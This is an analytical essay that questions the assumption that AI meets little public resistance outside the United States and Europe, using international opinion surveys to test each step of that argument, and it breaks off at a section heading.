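# Cultural resistance to AI outside the United States and Europe, and its effect on the adoption of transformative AI

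## The claim that AI meets little resistance outside the West

Cultural resistance to artificial intelligence (AI) is unwillingness to use, accept or permit it because of values, identity, livelihood or distrust. Examples include a translator who refuses to use AI because it is taking her work and a congregation that objects to machine-written sermons. The term does not cover lack of access, as when a farmer has no internet connection or a hospital cannot afford AI.

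In North America such resistance now has political consequences. In July 2026 New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. A month earlier, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them outright. GZERO's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026), an analysis of attitudes around the world, contrasts these decisions with a much warmer reception elsewhere, under the heading "Asia and the Global South embrace AI".

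Many people who argue about AI policy assume that public opposition outside the United States and Europe is too weak to slow AI much. Few people defend this "low-resistance assumption" in its own right. It usually appears as a premise in arguments about Western governments, most often the argument that they should regulate less.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI is much lower in Western countries, as *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reported. He cited Stanford figures in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against 39 percent of Americans, and worried that with 1,200 different state laws on AI, "we could lose the AI race". Two months earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that China would win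 that race. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he gave Western cynicism as one reason, along with export restrictions and China's easier access to energy, and that he later walked the remark back. Business leaders already feared in 2024 that pessimism would make the United States and its allies less competitive, according to *Western countries are more pessimistic about AI* (Axios, 2024). Google's James Manyika also said that the Global South is more optimistic about AI than the US, but without describing a race. *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that he pointed to progress in diagnosing disease and translating languages for people outside the US and Europe.

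Some people who argue this way stand to gain from the conclusion, though their premise may still be true. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the prospect of a Chinese victory to press for less regulation and military partnerships, among other things, but acknowledges that some of them believe China could win.

### The chain of inference

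Spelled out, the argument contains five claims, each of which is supposed to support the next.

1. People outside the West view AI favourably.
2. So few of them organise against it.
3. So their governments place few restrictions on it.
4. So people, firms and public bodies there take it up faster.
5. So transformative AI goes ahead there even if the West holds back.

Hardly anyone states every step of this argument. Sacks went from attitudes to regulation to the race without mentioning protest. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, which opposes the senator's call for a moratorium, used only the last step, that China is not slowing down and so America should not either. But anyone who argues from foreign optimism that Western restraint is futile relies on the steps in between, even if they leave them unstated.

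The surveys that people quote mostly show that Asians or Latin Americans are keener on AI than North Americans are, which doesn't establish that their resistance is low. A public can be calmer than the American one and still uneasy enough to cause trouble. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, finds more people concerned than excited. Enthusiasm and worry can also rise together. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the global share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 percent in a year, and the share who say such products make them nervous also rose, to 52 percent.

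Opposition to AI can appear even where most people favour it, because a protest needs only a few people who care a great deal, and a poll gives them no extra weight. Suppose that four in five people in a country of 50 million welcome AI, and that a company plans a data centre beside a reservoir on which 30,000 farmers depend. If every one of those farmers turned against AI and blocked the road, national approval would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Something close to this has happened in India, where, according to GZERO, 71 percent of people think AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs, yet activists marched against a $15 billion data centre complex that Google plans in Visakhapatnam. Conversely, where protest is dangerous, people may dislike AI and stay at home, so the absence of protest is poor evidence of approval.

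Governments can restrict AI without public protest. For example, a ministry could block a popular chatbot for giving a rude answer about the president, even if no citizen had asked it to. A public that likes AI may also be content to see it regulated. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 81 percent of people in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, against 31 percent in the United States, the lowest figure of any country in the survey. Such trust gives a government room to restrict AI or to leave it alone. The figures don't show which it will do, but they make it risky to assume that a public optimistic about AI opposes regulation.

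Few restrictions do not guarantee fast adoption. A country with no AI law and a keen public will still adopt AI slowly, for reasons unrelated to resistance, if its clinics lose power for six hours a day and the available models handle its main language badly. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies, though he thinks better governance could still help businesses use AI. Wealth does not guarantee fast adoption either. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* cites Microsoft estimates that put use of AI tools under 30 percent in Denmark, around 35 percent in the United Kingdom and over 60 percent in Singapore. Singapore's figure fits the assumption that AI meets little resistance outside the West, but Denmark's suggests that people with money and good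 internet connections may still not bother to use AI.

Even fast adoption might not carry a country to transformative AI. If every office in a country ran on a model from one American company, and Washington ordered the company to suspend foreign service, adoption would fall from nearly complete to close to zero overnight. In 2026, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the Trump administration effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5, the leading model of the time, by using its export control powers in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Western restraint can therefore affect countries that never chose it. How much it affects them depends on what other suppliers they have, and *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes China, India and the Gulf states as a growing source of alternatives for the rest of the Global South.

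If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 41 percent. This number is only an illustration, because the steps are probably not independent. A government that crushes protest, for example, can also push adoption.

Even if that chain of reasoning fails, its conclusion could still be true, because another argument reaches it based entirely on competition rather than public attitudes. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that bans can only delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and that a nation that declines AI will soon fall far behind. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu had already judged it unlikely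 that regulation would block explosive economic growth driven by AI, partly because governments would coordinate imperfectly.

The two arguments fit together poorly, though people sometimes use them as if each strengthened the other. If competition overrides everything, a hostile public in Jakarta would matter no more than one in Berlin, and there is no need to assume that resistance is low. If publics and governments can steer technology, as Drago argues against Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, then resistance matters wherever it occurs, and someone has to find out how much there is.

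### Resistance to what, and adoption of what

Someone who gladly uses AI can still oppose some of its uses. A delivery rider may practise English with a chatbot and also strike against the algorithm that sets his pay. It helps to distinguish resistance to using AI from resistance to being subject to it, to hosting its infrastructure, and to developing it at all.

Resistance to using AI lowers adoption directly, one person or firm at a time. People who resist being subject to AI object to a system that somebody else chose for them, such as one that ranks their benefit claims or monitors their street. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI from below, includes a case from Argentina in which critics attacked a system for predicting teenage pregnancy because it oversimplified complex social problems, an objection that better predictions would not have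 resolved. In other cases in the study, challengers held that a use of AI was wrong however well the system performed. Such disputes tend to end in limits on a particular application, and they can be fierce even in a country where nearly everyone has a chatbot on their phone.

Opposition to infrastructure is local, and its effect depends on whether another province will accept the data centre. Opposition to development, which aims to stop or slow the building of more capable models, can have a direct effect only in the few countries where developers are building them. A protest in Lima, for example, would have no local frontier developer to target.

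Organised opposition is collective action against an AI product, project or policy, such as a strike or a lawsuit. Most survey questions do not measure it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses answers to a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It avoids calling the answers "support" or "opposition", because judging a technology's effect on humanity is different from backing a policy. It also borrows a distinction between being willing to use AI, being willing to hand decisions to it, and thinking it desirable for society. The survey question concerns only the last.

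Adoption is the use of AI by people, firms and governments, whatever they think of it. A clerk who uses an AI system her employer installed has adopted it, even if she hates it.

Transformative AI means something much bigger than the AI products people now adopt. The term goes back to a 2016 post by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which used it for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers misunderstood this definition. Other writers have added to the confusion by using the term for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI "transformative" if it could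 irreversibly change most important aspects of life, and reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. That larger scale is the one that matters for the claim about displacement, the movement of AI development or use from a country that restricts it to one that permits it.

Today's products differ greatly from transformative AI, which weakens the whole argument. When people in Lagos or Bangkok tell a pollster that AI excites them, they presumably have in mind something like the assistant on their phone. Their favourable answers may be poor evidence of how they would receive AI that could do most of the jobs in their city.

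### Why "non-Western" is a poor unit

"The West" in this debate usually means the United States and Europe, and loosely includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This treats the rest of the world as a single region with a single attitude, though it includes Japan, Nigeria, China and Brazil, and the chain from cultural resistance to slower adoption is likely to fail at a different place in each. Japan is a rich democracy where little besides personal preference stops people from using AI. In Nigeria, cost and access could hold adoption down however people feel. China is a one-party state that builds its own leading models, and GZERO notes that its political system makes it difficult to organise against data centres, whereas Brazilians can protest and sue.

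The share of jobs exposed to AI also varies by country. GZERO attributes enthusiasm for AI in Asia and the Global South to opportunity, and cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI threatens about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and over 14 percent in advanced economies. This difference might explain attitudes in Nigeria, but it cannot explain those in Japan or Singapore, which are advanced economies.

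There is some direct evidence that "outside the West" is not a coherent category. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, which did not include China or Brazil. They grouped the countries by values and social make-up, deliberately leaving out attitudes to AI, and only then examined the AI question. The percentages below cover evaluators, the people who gave a favourable or unfavourable opinion.

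| Countries | Evaluators who call AI good for humanity |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% |
| Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |

Japan, Taiwan and Thailand fall in the same group as Sweden and the United States. That group is somewhat more favourable to AI than the group that includes Nigeria and Kenya, the opposite of what one would expect if AI met little resistance outside the West. The top figure is somewhat suspect because it excludes everyone who had not heard of AI or had no opinion, which makes those who gave one a select group, especially in Indonesia and Egypt.

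Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They trained a statistical model on 23 countries to distinguish AI's admirers from its critics, then tested it on a country they had left out, repeating this with different countries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.65, but it scored below 0.55 in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. The patterns that distinguish admirers from critics in other countries are almost no help in predicting opinion in these four. Even within countries, describing cultures as for or against AI seems exaggerated. When the researchers sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, differences between the profiles accounted for 0.7 percent of the variation in opinion.

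Treating all countries outside the West as one group also blurs the question of whether transformative AI could go ahead without the West with the question of whether countries across Asia, Africa and Latin America would adopt it. Transformative AI could go ahead in a single country with enough engineers, chips and electricity. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how one leading country might come to produce over 99 percent of global output. Adoption across the three regions, however, depends on the resistance in each country. Evidence about China is therefore highly relevant to the first question but not very relevant to the second.

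### What the different kinds of evidence can test

Surveys can show whether people view AI favourably, but not what follows from those views. Their results depend heavily on whom they reach. An online panel, a pool of internet users recruited by a polling firm, will miss most of the poor in a poor country, while a probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. Research into why people like or dislike AI can help predict whether favourable attitudes will last once the technology starts to make people worse off in some way.

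Comparing surveys with records of use, country by country, can show whether adoption is higher where approval is higher. If it is not, the steps between approval and adoption hardly matter. Reports of protests, strikes and lawsuits can help show whether opposition is rare, though they miss protests that no newspaper covers. The decisions of regulators and courts show how many restrictions there are, and the reasons officials give can help show whether public pressure played any part. China needs separate treatment because the argument depends on it most and because people there have reasons to be careful about what they tell pollsters.

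Earlier technologies are the only cases old enough to trace from public feeling to eventual use, although few of them promised anything on the scale of transformative AI. Published scenarios help show how much weight forecasters put on the assumption of little resistance outside the West, and whether their conclusions would hold without it, but they are not evidence about resistance itself.

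## Surveys of internet users: a large gap between regions

Claims that people in Asia or Latin America are optimistic about AI usually draw on surveys of internet users, which find a large gap between regions. For the fifth edition of its annual AI Monitor, the market research company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between March 20 and April 3, 2026. It surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 15 countries, for a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, and about 500 in each of the other 17, for a margin of roughly 5 points. Respondents said whether they agreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited" and the same statement with "nervous" in place of "excited".

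| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

The regional figures are country averages, unweighted by population, and "North America" covers only the United States and Canada. The Asia-Pacific figure includes Australia and New Zealand, where people feel much as Americans do about AI. The eight Asian countries alone average 71 percent excited and 49 percent nervous, so the gap in excitement between Asia and the West is wider than the regional averages show. The gap also varies by country. Excitement reaches 83 percent in China but is 47 percent in Japan and Chile, the same as in Spain and Italy.

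South Africa is the only African country in the AI Monitor. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, also covers Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,000 in each country. Each person was randomly assigned questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

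In emerging economies, 74 percent of people felt at least moderately excited about AI, against 51 percent in advanced ones. The shares willing to trust it were 57 and 39 percent, and the shares who accepted its use were 84 and 65 percent. "Accepted" is generous, because it includes people who accepted AI only "moderately". Across all 47 countries, just a third accepted it "highly" or "completely". The split between emerging and advanced economies also differs from the split between the West and everyone else, since Poland, Hungary and Romania count as emerging, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel as advanced. Trust was highest in Nigeria, at 79 percent, and lowest in Finland and Japan. (One widely read account, Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*, turned a result upside down: 58 percent of respondents called AI systems trustworthy, not untrustworthy.)

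A June 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First produced a similar ranking. It asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reported that Nigerians were the most positive on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative. GZERO did not publish percentages, so its report gives little indication of the size of the gap. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

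The charity Restless Development, with academics from Makerere and Cambridge universities, surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 (Stuff, 2026). The survey covered India, Nepal and eight African countries (Angola, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe), and included the United Kingdom for comparison. Nearly 80 percent of participants expected AI to improve their education and learning, and half expected it to improve their employment and economic opportunities within five years. Only 14 percent had earned any income directly from AI tools.

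### Enthusiasm and worry

India is the clearest case of enthusiasm and worry going together. In the Ipsos survey, 79 percent of Indians said AI made them excited, against 33 percent of Americans, but nearly equal shares said it made them nervous (63 percent of Indians and 64 percent of Americans). Since 79 and 63 add up to 142, at least 42 percent of Indian respondents must have agreed with both statements. In Germany and Poland, less than half of respondents said they were excited, and less than half said they were nervous. Ipsos' summary of the results, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), also reports that in many cases the same people feel both emotions.

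Nervousness about AI does not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. The seven most nervous countries are India and the six mainly English-speaking ones: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Ireland and Britain. The other nine European countries average 47 percent, slightly below the eight Asian ones. If nervousness led to resistance, Thailand (61 percent) should have more resistance than Germany (41 percent).

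Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, may partly explain why Indians agreed with both statements. Clear majorities of Indians agreed with all eleven general statements in the survey, and 81 percent agreed that they trust people not to discriminate. But this bias cannot account for the whole difference between India and America. When asked whether AI would make their country's economy better, worse or neither, 65 percent of Indians chose "better", compared with 24 percent of Americans. The Japanese figure was also 24 percent, although the Japanese were more excited than Americans about AI products.

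The Melbourne study also found that emerging and advanced economies differed more in excitement than in worry. Excitement was 23 points higher in emerging economies, but worry was only 8 points lower, at 56 percent compared with 64. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about particular risks, such as cyberattacks, misinformation and job loss, 78 percent of people in emerging economies were concerned, and 79 percent in advanced ones.

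How worried a country appears depends heavily on the survey question. In the Melbourne study, 70 percent of Japanese and 75 percent of Brazilians were worried about AI. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, only 31 percent of Japanese and 41 percent of Brazilians were nervous. Time explains little of this gap, because the Ipsos figures for 2025 were similar, at 29 and 46 percent. A more likely reason is that the Melbourne study asked how worried people felt and counted everyone who answered "moderately" or more, whereas Ipsos counted only those who agreed with a statement. It is therefore safer to rank countries within one survey than to compare levels across two.

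Repeated surveys show that enthusiasm for AI has fallen in several countries outside the United States and Europe. Gillespie and colleagues found that between late 2022 and late 2024, the share of Brazilians worried about AI rose from 49 to 75 percent, while the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71 to 44 percent. In India, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 72 to 55 percent. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI in India then rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase in any country surveyed. Between 2025 and 2026, agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos compared. In Indonesia it fell from 85 to 77 percent, still far above the American figure of 38 percent.

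Among the young adults surveyed in Africa and South Asia, daily users of AI tended to be more worried about it, above all about who owns their data and about the power of AI companies. According to Stuff, some respondents called AI tools "Americanised" and feared that they would marginalize local languages further. A Ugandan complained that AI is poor at Luganda spelling and grammar. These objections are cultural, but the people who raised them wanted AI that works in their languages, which is a reason to build more of it.

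### Jobs

The Ipsos answers suggest that people outside the West like AI despite being more likely than people in the West to expect it to take their jobs. In the table, the fourth column gives the share who expect AI to improve the job market in the next three to five years, and the last gives the share who think AI is likely to replace their current job within five years.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Better job market | Own job replaced |
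|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 45% | 64% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 37% | 56% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 14% | 40% |
| South Africa | 68% | 53% | 43% | 46% |
| Brazil | 52% | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 17% | 36% |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | 14% | 16% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 18% | 25% |

Thais are more than twice as likely as Americans to think AI will replace them, and also more than twice as excited about it. South Korea is the oddest case, because Koreans are nearly as excited as Indonesians, yet only 14 percent expect a better job market and 55 percent expect a worse one, compared with 18 and 55 percent of Americans. People who enjoy AI products may therefore be about as pessimistic about its effect on employment as people who dislike them.

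People can expect AI to replace their job without fearing it. In India, 63 percent of people thought AI would make their job better, so some of them must also have said that it would probably replace that job. Perhaps they expected to move to something better paid, or took "replace" to mean taking over the dull parts. Still, many people in these countries said that their present job may not survive until 2031. If they are right and no better job appears, their present excitement will not be a good predictor of how they react.

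In the Melbourne study by Gillespie and colleagues, 46 percent of people in emerging economies said they had experienced or observed job loss due to AI, against 34 percent in advanced ones. Job loss was the main concern, or tied for it, in only five countries, four of which were Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

### Particular uses, data centres and regulation

People in the countries more excited about AI were also more comfortable with being judged by it. Ipsos asked how comfortable people were with AI doing most of the work in various tasks. For screening job applicants, 76 percent of Indians, 66 percent of South Africans and 54 percent of Brazilians were comfortable, compared with 38 percent of Americans and 18 percent of the French. This regional gap is at least as wide as the gap in excitement, and comfort with a specific use of AI is closer to permitting it than general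 excitement is.

Approval was weaker on the environment. On average, 49 percent of people agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its harm to the environment, and only China, India and Thailand reached two in three. These figures, from the chart in Ipsos's report, contradict the report's introduction, where Ipsos writes that at least two in three people agree in every country. In Brazil, 42 percent agreed and 43 percent disagreed. A company planning a data centre there could not assume from the country's general optimism about AI that the public would accept the centre's use of water and electricity.

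Trust in governments to regulate AI responsibly divides less clearly by region. The figures Stanford HAI published in 2026 come from an earlier Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. The average was 54 percent. Trust was especially high in Southeast Asia, at 70 percent in Thailand, 73 percent in Malaysia and higher still in Singapore and Indonesia. Chile and Mexico reached 67 percent. But Japan, at 32 percent, was only a point above the United States, and South Korea and Brazil, at 46 and 48 percent, were close to Sweden and the Netherlands.

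Ipsos (2025) noted that many of the countries where people were most excited about AI also had high trust in government regulation. People may worry less about AI when they believe it is competently regulated. It is equally possible that people in some countries give favourable answers about both technology and government. Neither explanation fits South Korea well, where excitement was high but trust was below average.

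Gillespie and colleagues asked instead whether people agreed that AI regulation was needed. A majority agreed in every country surveyed except India, where 48 percent did. Majorities in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates thought there was already too much regulation. On this evidence, India looks like the least promising of the surveyed countries for restrictions on AI.

Another question gave the opposite impression. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked whether it mattered more to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. The country results, published by Stanford HAI, showed India among the countries most in favor of protection: 54 percent of Indians chose it, against 44 percent of Americans and 29 percent of Nigerians. People may associate "regulation" in the abstract with paperwork and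 delay, but associate protecting an industry with protecting its workers. A government that wanted to shield Indian workers from AI might find more support than the Melbourne figures suggest. In the ten poorer countries of the youth survey, respondents also overwhelmingly wanted governments rather than technology companies to set the rules.

### Who answers these surveys

Online panels are least representative in the countries that matter most to the argument. In its methodology note, Ipsos treats 17 of its 32 national samples as representative of adults under 75. It describes the other 15 as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and advises reading their results as the views of the more "connected" part of each country. Six of the 15 are in Asia (mainland China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) and five are in Latin America (Brazil, Chile, Colombia,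 Mexico and Peru). The other four are Ireland, Israel, South Africa and Türkiye.

Ireland is the only Western country with a skewed sample, and Argentina, Japan and South Korea are the only non-Western countries with representative ones. Excitement averages 65 percent in the 14 non-Western countries with skewed samples, 55 percent in the three with representative samples, and 37 percent in the 14 Western countries with representative samples. A gap therefore remains when the samples are comparable, but the non-Western average covers only three countries, and South Korea raises it considerably. Argentina (43 percent) and Japan (47 percent) fall within the European range.

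The skew probably makes people look keener on AI than they are, because the samples include too many people with higher incomes, who Ipsos found were the least nervous about AI and the most positive. Ipsos weights its answers to match each country's census. This corrects for having too many young men, for example, but not for any difference in opinion between a young man with a laptop in Jakarta and one without internet access in rural Sulawesi.

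Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to national populations by age, gender and region where they could. Even so, half of the respondents had a university education, and 92 percent of the Nigerians said they used AI tools at least every few months, which is implausible for Nigeria as a whole. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian sample was disproportionately urban and highly educated. The differences between emerging and advanced economies persist after the researchers control for age and education, but people who never joined a survey panel may still think differently from those who did.

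The youth survey is even less reliable as a guide to national opinion. It averaged fewer than 190 participants per country, and the account in Stuff does not explain how the researchers found them. Two-thirds of participants used AI every day, although in every African country surveyed except Nigeria, more than half said that high data costs limited their access.

A company can reasonably survey internet users to find out whether office workers in Bangkok will pay for an AI assistant. Such surveys are a poor guide to whether farmers will object to a data centre or street traders to an automated tax system, because the panels leave out many of these people, and only surveys that also reach people offline include their views.

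## Surveys of whole populations: a smaller and less regular gap

Interviewing people who are not online is slow. For the World Risk Poll, which the polling company Gallup runs for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup usually draws 100 to 125 small areas at random in a poorer country and gives an interviewer a starting address in each. From there, the interviewer turns right and tries every third household, making up to three attempts at each. Software then picks one resident aged 15 or over at random in each household.

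Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries, the World Risk Poll and the World Values Survey are large studies designed to represent whole populations, including people who are offline. In all three, the gap in attitudes to AI between the West and everywhere else is smaller than it is among internet users. It is also less regular, because some regions look favourable to AI in one study and hostile in another.

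These samples also have weaknesses. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), the median response rate in 2025 was 72 percent in Eastern Africa and 65 percent in Southern Asia, but 4 percent in Eastern Asia and 3 percent in Northern and Western Europe, where Gallup mostly interviews by telephone. The few Danes or Japanese who respond may be unusual, so the results from poor countries could well be more reliable. The lack of good data on China is a bigger problem. Gallup has used an opt-in web panel there since 2023, and neither Pew's 25-country survey nor the World Values Survey data include China. None of the three studies therefore has a probability sample of China more recent than 2021.

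### More concern than excitement

Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and offered three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Outside the United States its interviewers reached 28,333 adults between January and April 2025. They worked face to face in Latin America, Africa, India, Indonesia, Israel and Türkiye, and by telephone in Japan, South Korea, Canada and Europe. In the median country, 34 percent were mainly concerned, 16 percent mainly excited and 42 percent both equally. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. These are the figures for Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025):

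| Country | Mainly excited | Mainly concerned | Both equally | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 32% | 49% | 5% | 43% |
| Japan | 16% | 28% | 55% | 1% | 11% |
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% | 21% |
| Israel | 29% | 21% | 34% | 16% | 18% |
| Türkiye | 19% | 26% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Kenya | 17% | 31% | 43% | 10% | 49% |
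| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
| South Africa | 18% | 30% | 42% | 10% | 34% |
| Argentina | 13% | 39% | 41% | 6% | 28% |
| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% | 30% |
| Mexico | 13% | 35% | 47% | 6% | 27% |

Israel and South Korea were the only two of these countries where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. In most of the countries, the largest group said they were equally excited and concerned, which could mean they felt both strongly or hardly felt either.

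On average, 17 percent of people in these twelve countries were mainly excited, compared with 15 percent in the other thirteen (the United States, Canada, Australia and ten European countries). This 2-point gap is far smaller than the gap of more than 30 points between Asia and Europe in Ipsos's online survey. The averages for concern differ more, at 29 percent in the twelve countries and 40 percent in the thirteen. Part of that difference arises because a tenth of people in the twelve gave no answer, compared with 2 percent in the thirteen. Among those who answered, the averages are 32 percent in the twelve and 41 percent in the thirteen.

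The remaining gap also varies by region and country. The three Latin American countries averaged 41 percent mainly concerned, slightly above the European average of 37, and people there were also less excited than Europeans. The four Asian countries averaged 24 percent. Germany (29 percent) and Sweden (31) were about as concerned as Kenya, South Africa and Indonesia. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy (50 percent each), Australia (49), Brazil (48), Greece (47) and Canada (45), which have little in common culturally.

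Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively also differed little by region, averaging 56 percent in the twelve countries and 53 percent in the thirteen. It was highest in India (89 percent) and lowest in Greece (22 percent). Argentina (33 percent) and Brazil (36 percent) were closer to Greece than to India. Far more Nigerians trusted the United States and China (79 percent each) than trusted Nigeria (46 percent), so Africans do not necessarily distrust AI governance because it is foreign.

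### The order of the regions changes

The World Risk Poll is older, and most of its answers about AI date from when few people had used a chatbot. In 2019 Gallup asked respondents whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", known as AI, would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses the answers of 154,195 people in 142 countries. *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that Latin America and the Caribbean was the most pessimistic region, with 49 percent expecting mostly harm, compared with 47 percent in North America, 43 percent in Europe, 25 percent in Southeast Asia and 11 percent in East Asia. In China the figure was 9 percent.

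Anyone who saw only those results would have put Latin America with the United States, and would have expected resistance to AI across the Americas. Gallup asked again in 2021, this time interviewing 125,911 people in 121 countries. The regional figures are in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022):

| Region | AI will mostly help | AI will mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% |
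| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% |
| Southern Europe | 44% | 35% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43% | 26% |
| Eastern Europe | 38% | 27% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% |
| Central Asia | 33% | 28% |
| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% |
| Middle East | 32% | 32% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% |
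| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% |

This is close to the opposite of the low-resistance assumption. Apart from Eastern Asia, the most favourable regions were European or Australasian, and in all four African regions more people expected harm than help. Of the ten countries with the widest margin in AI's favour, seven were in northern Europe and the others were South Korea, Japan and China. In Tanzania 62 percent of people expected mostly harm, as did 57 percent in Kenya and Uganda. Distrust was also more common in poorer countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* puts the share expecting harm at 35 percent in low-income countries and 34 percent in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 28 percent worldwide.

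The share of people who expected AI to do harm was 15 points lower in Latin America in 2021 than in 2019, and 13 points lower in North America. These drops are hard to interpret, because Lloyd's Register Foundation found almost no change, from 30 to 28 percent, across the countries that Gallup surveyed in both years. Either the share fell in the Americas and rose somewhere else, or the two teams of analysts treated people without an opinion differently.

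In Gallup's 2021 survey, Kenyans were much more pessimistic about AI than Americans, of whom 34 percent expected mostly harm. In Pew's 2025 survey, Kenyans were much less concerned than Americans, at 31 percent against 50. Different wording can easily shift the level of worry in every country, but it should be less likely to reverse the order of two countries. Americans may have turned against AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while Kenyans got to know it as a useful app. The definitions that interviewers read out may also explain the reversal. Gallup's mentioned robots that make their own decisions, which may well alarm people who know little about AI, whereas Pew's mentioned software that recognises speech or pictures. If opinions changed, African distrust has already faded, but if the definitions explain the reversal, distrust could return when AI starts to make decisions about people.

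A repeat of Gallup's question would help to settle this. The World Risk Poll ran again in 2023 and 2025, but Lloyd's Register Foundation mentions AI only as a topic of earlier waves and does not list it among the priorities for the 2025 questionnaire. That doesn't rule out a repeat, but the latest published answers are from 2021, and it would be a mistake to cite them as current opinion.

Also in 2021, 27 percent of people worldwide said they would feel safe riding in a car without a human driver, and 65 percent said they would not. The share who would feel safe was no higher than 45 percent in any country, even where the public expected AI to help the country.

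### People who have never heard of AI

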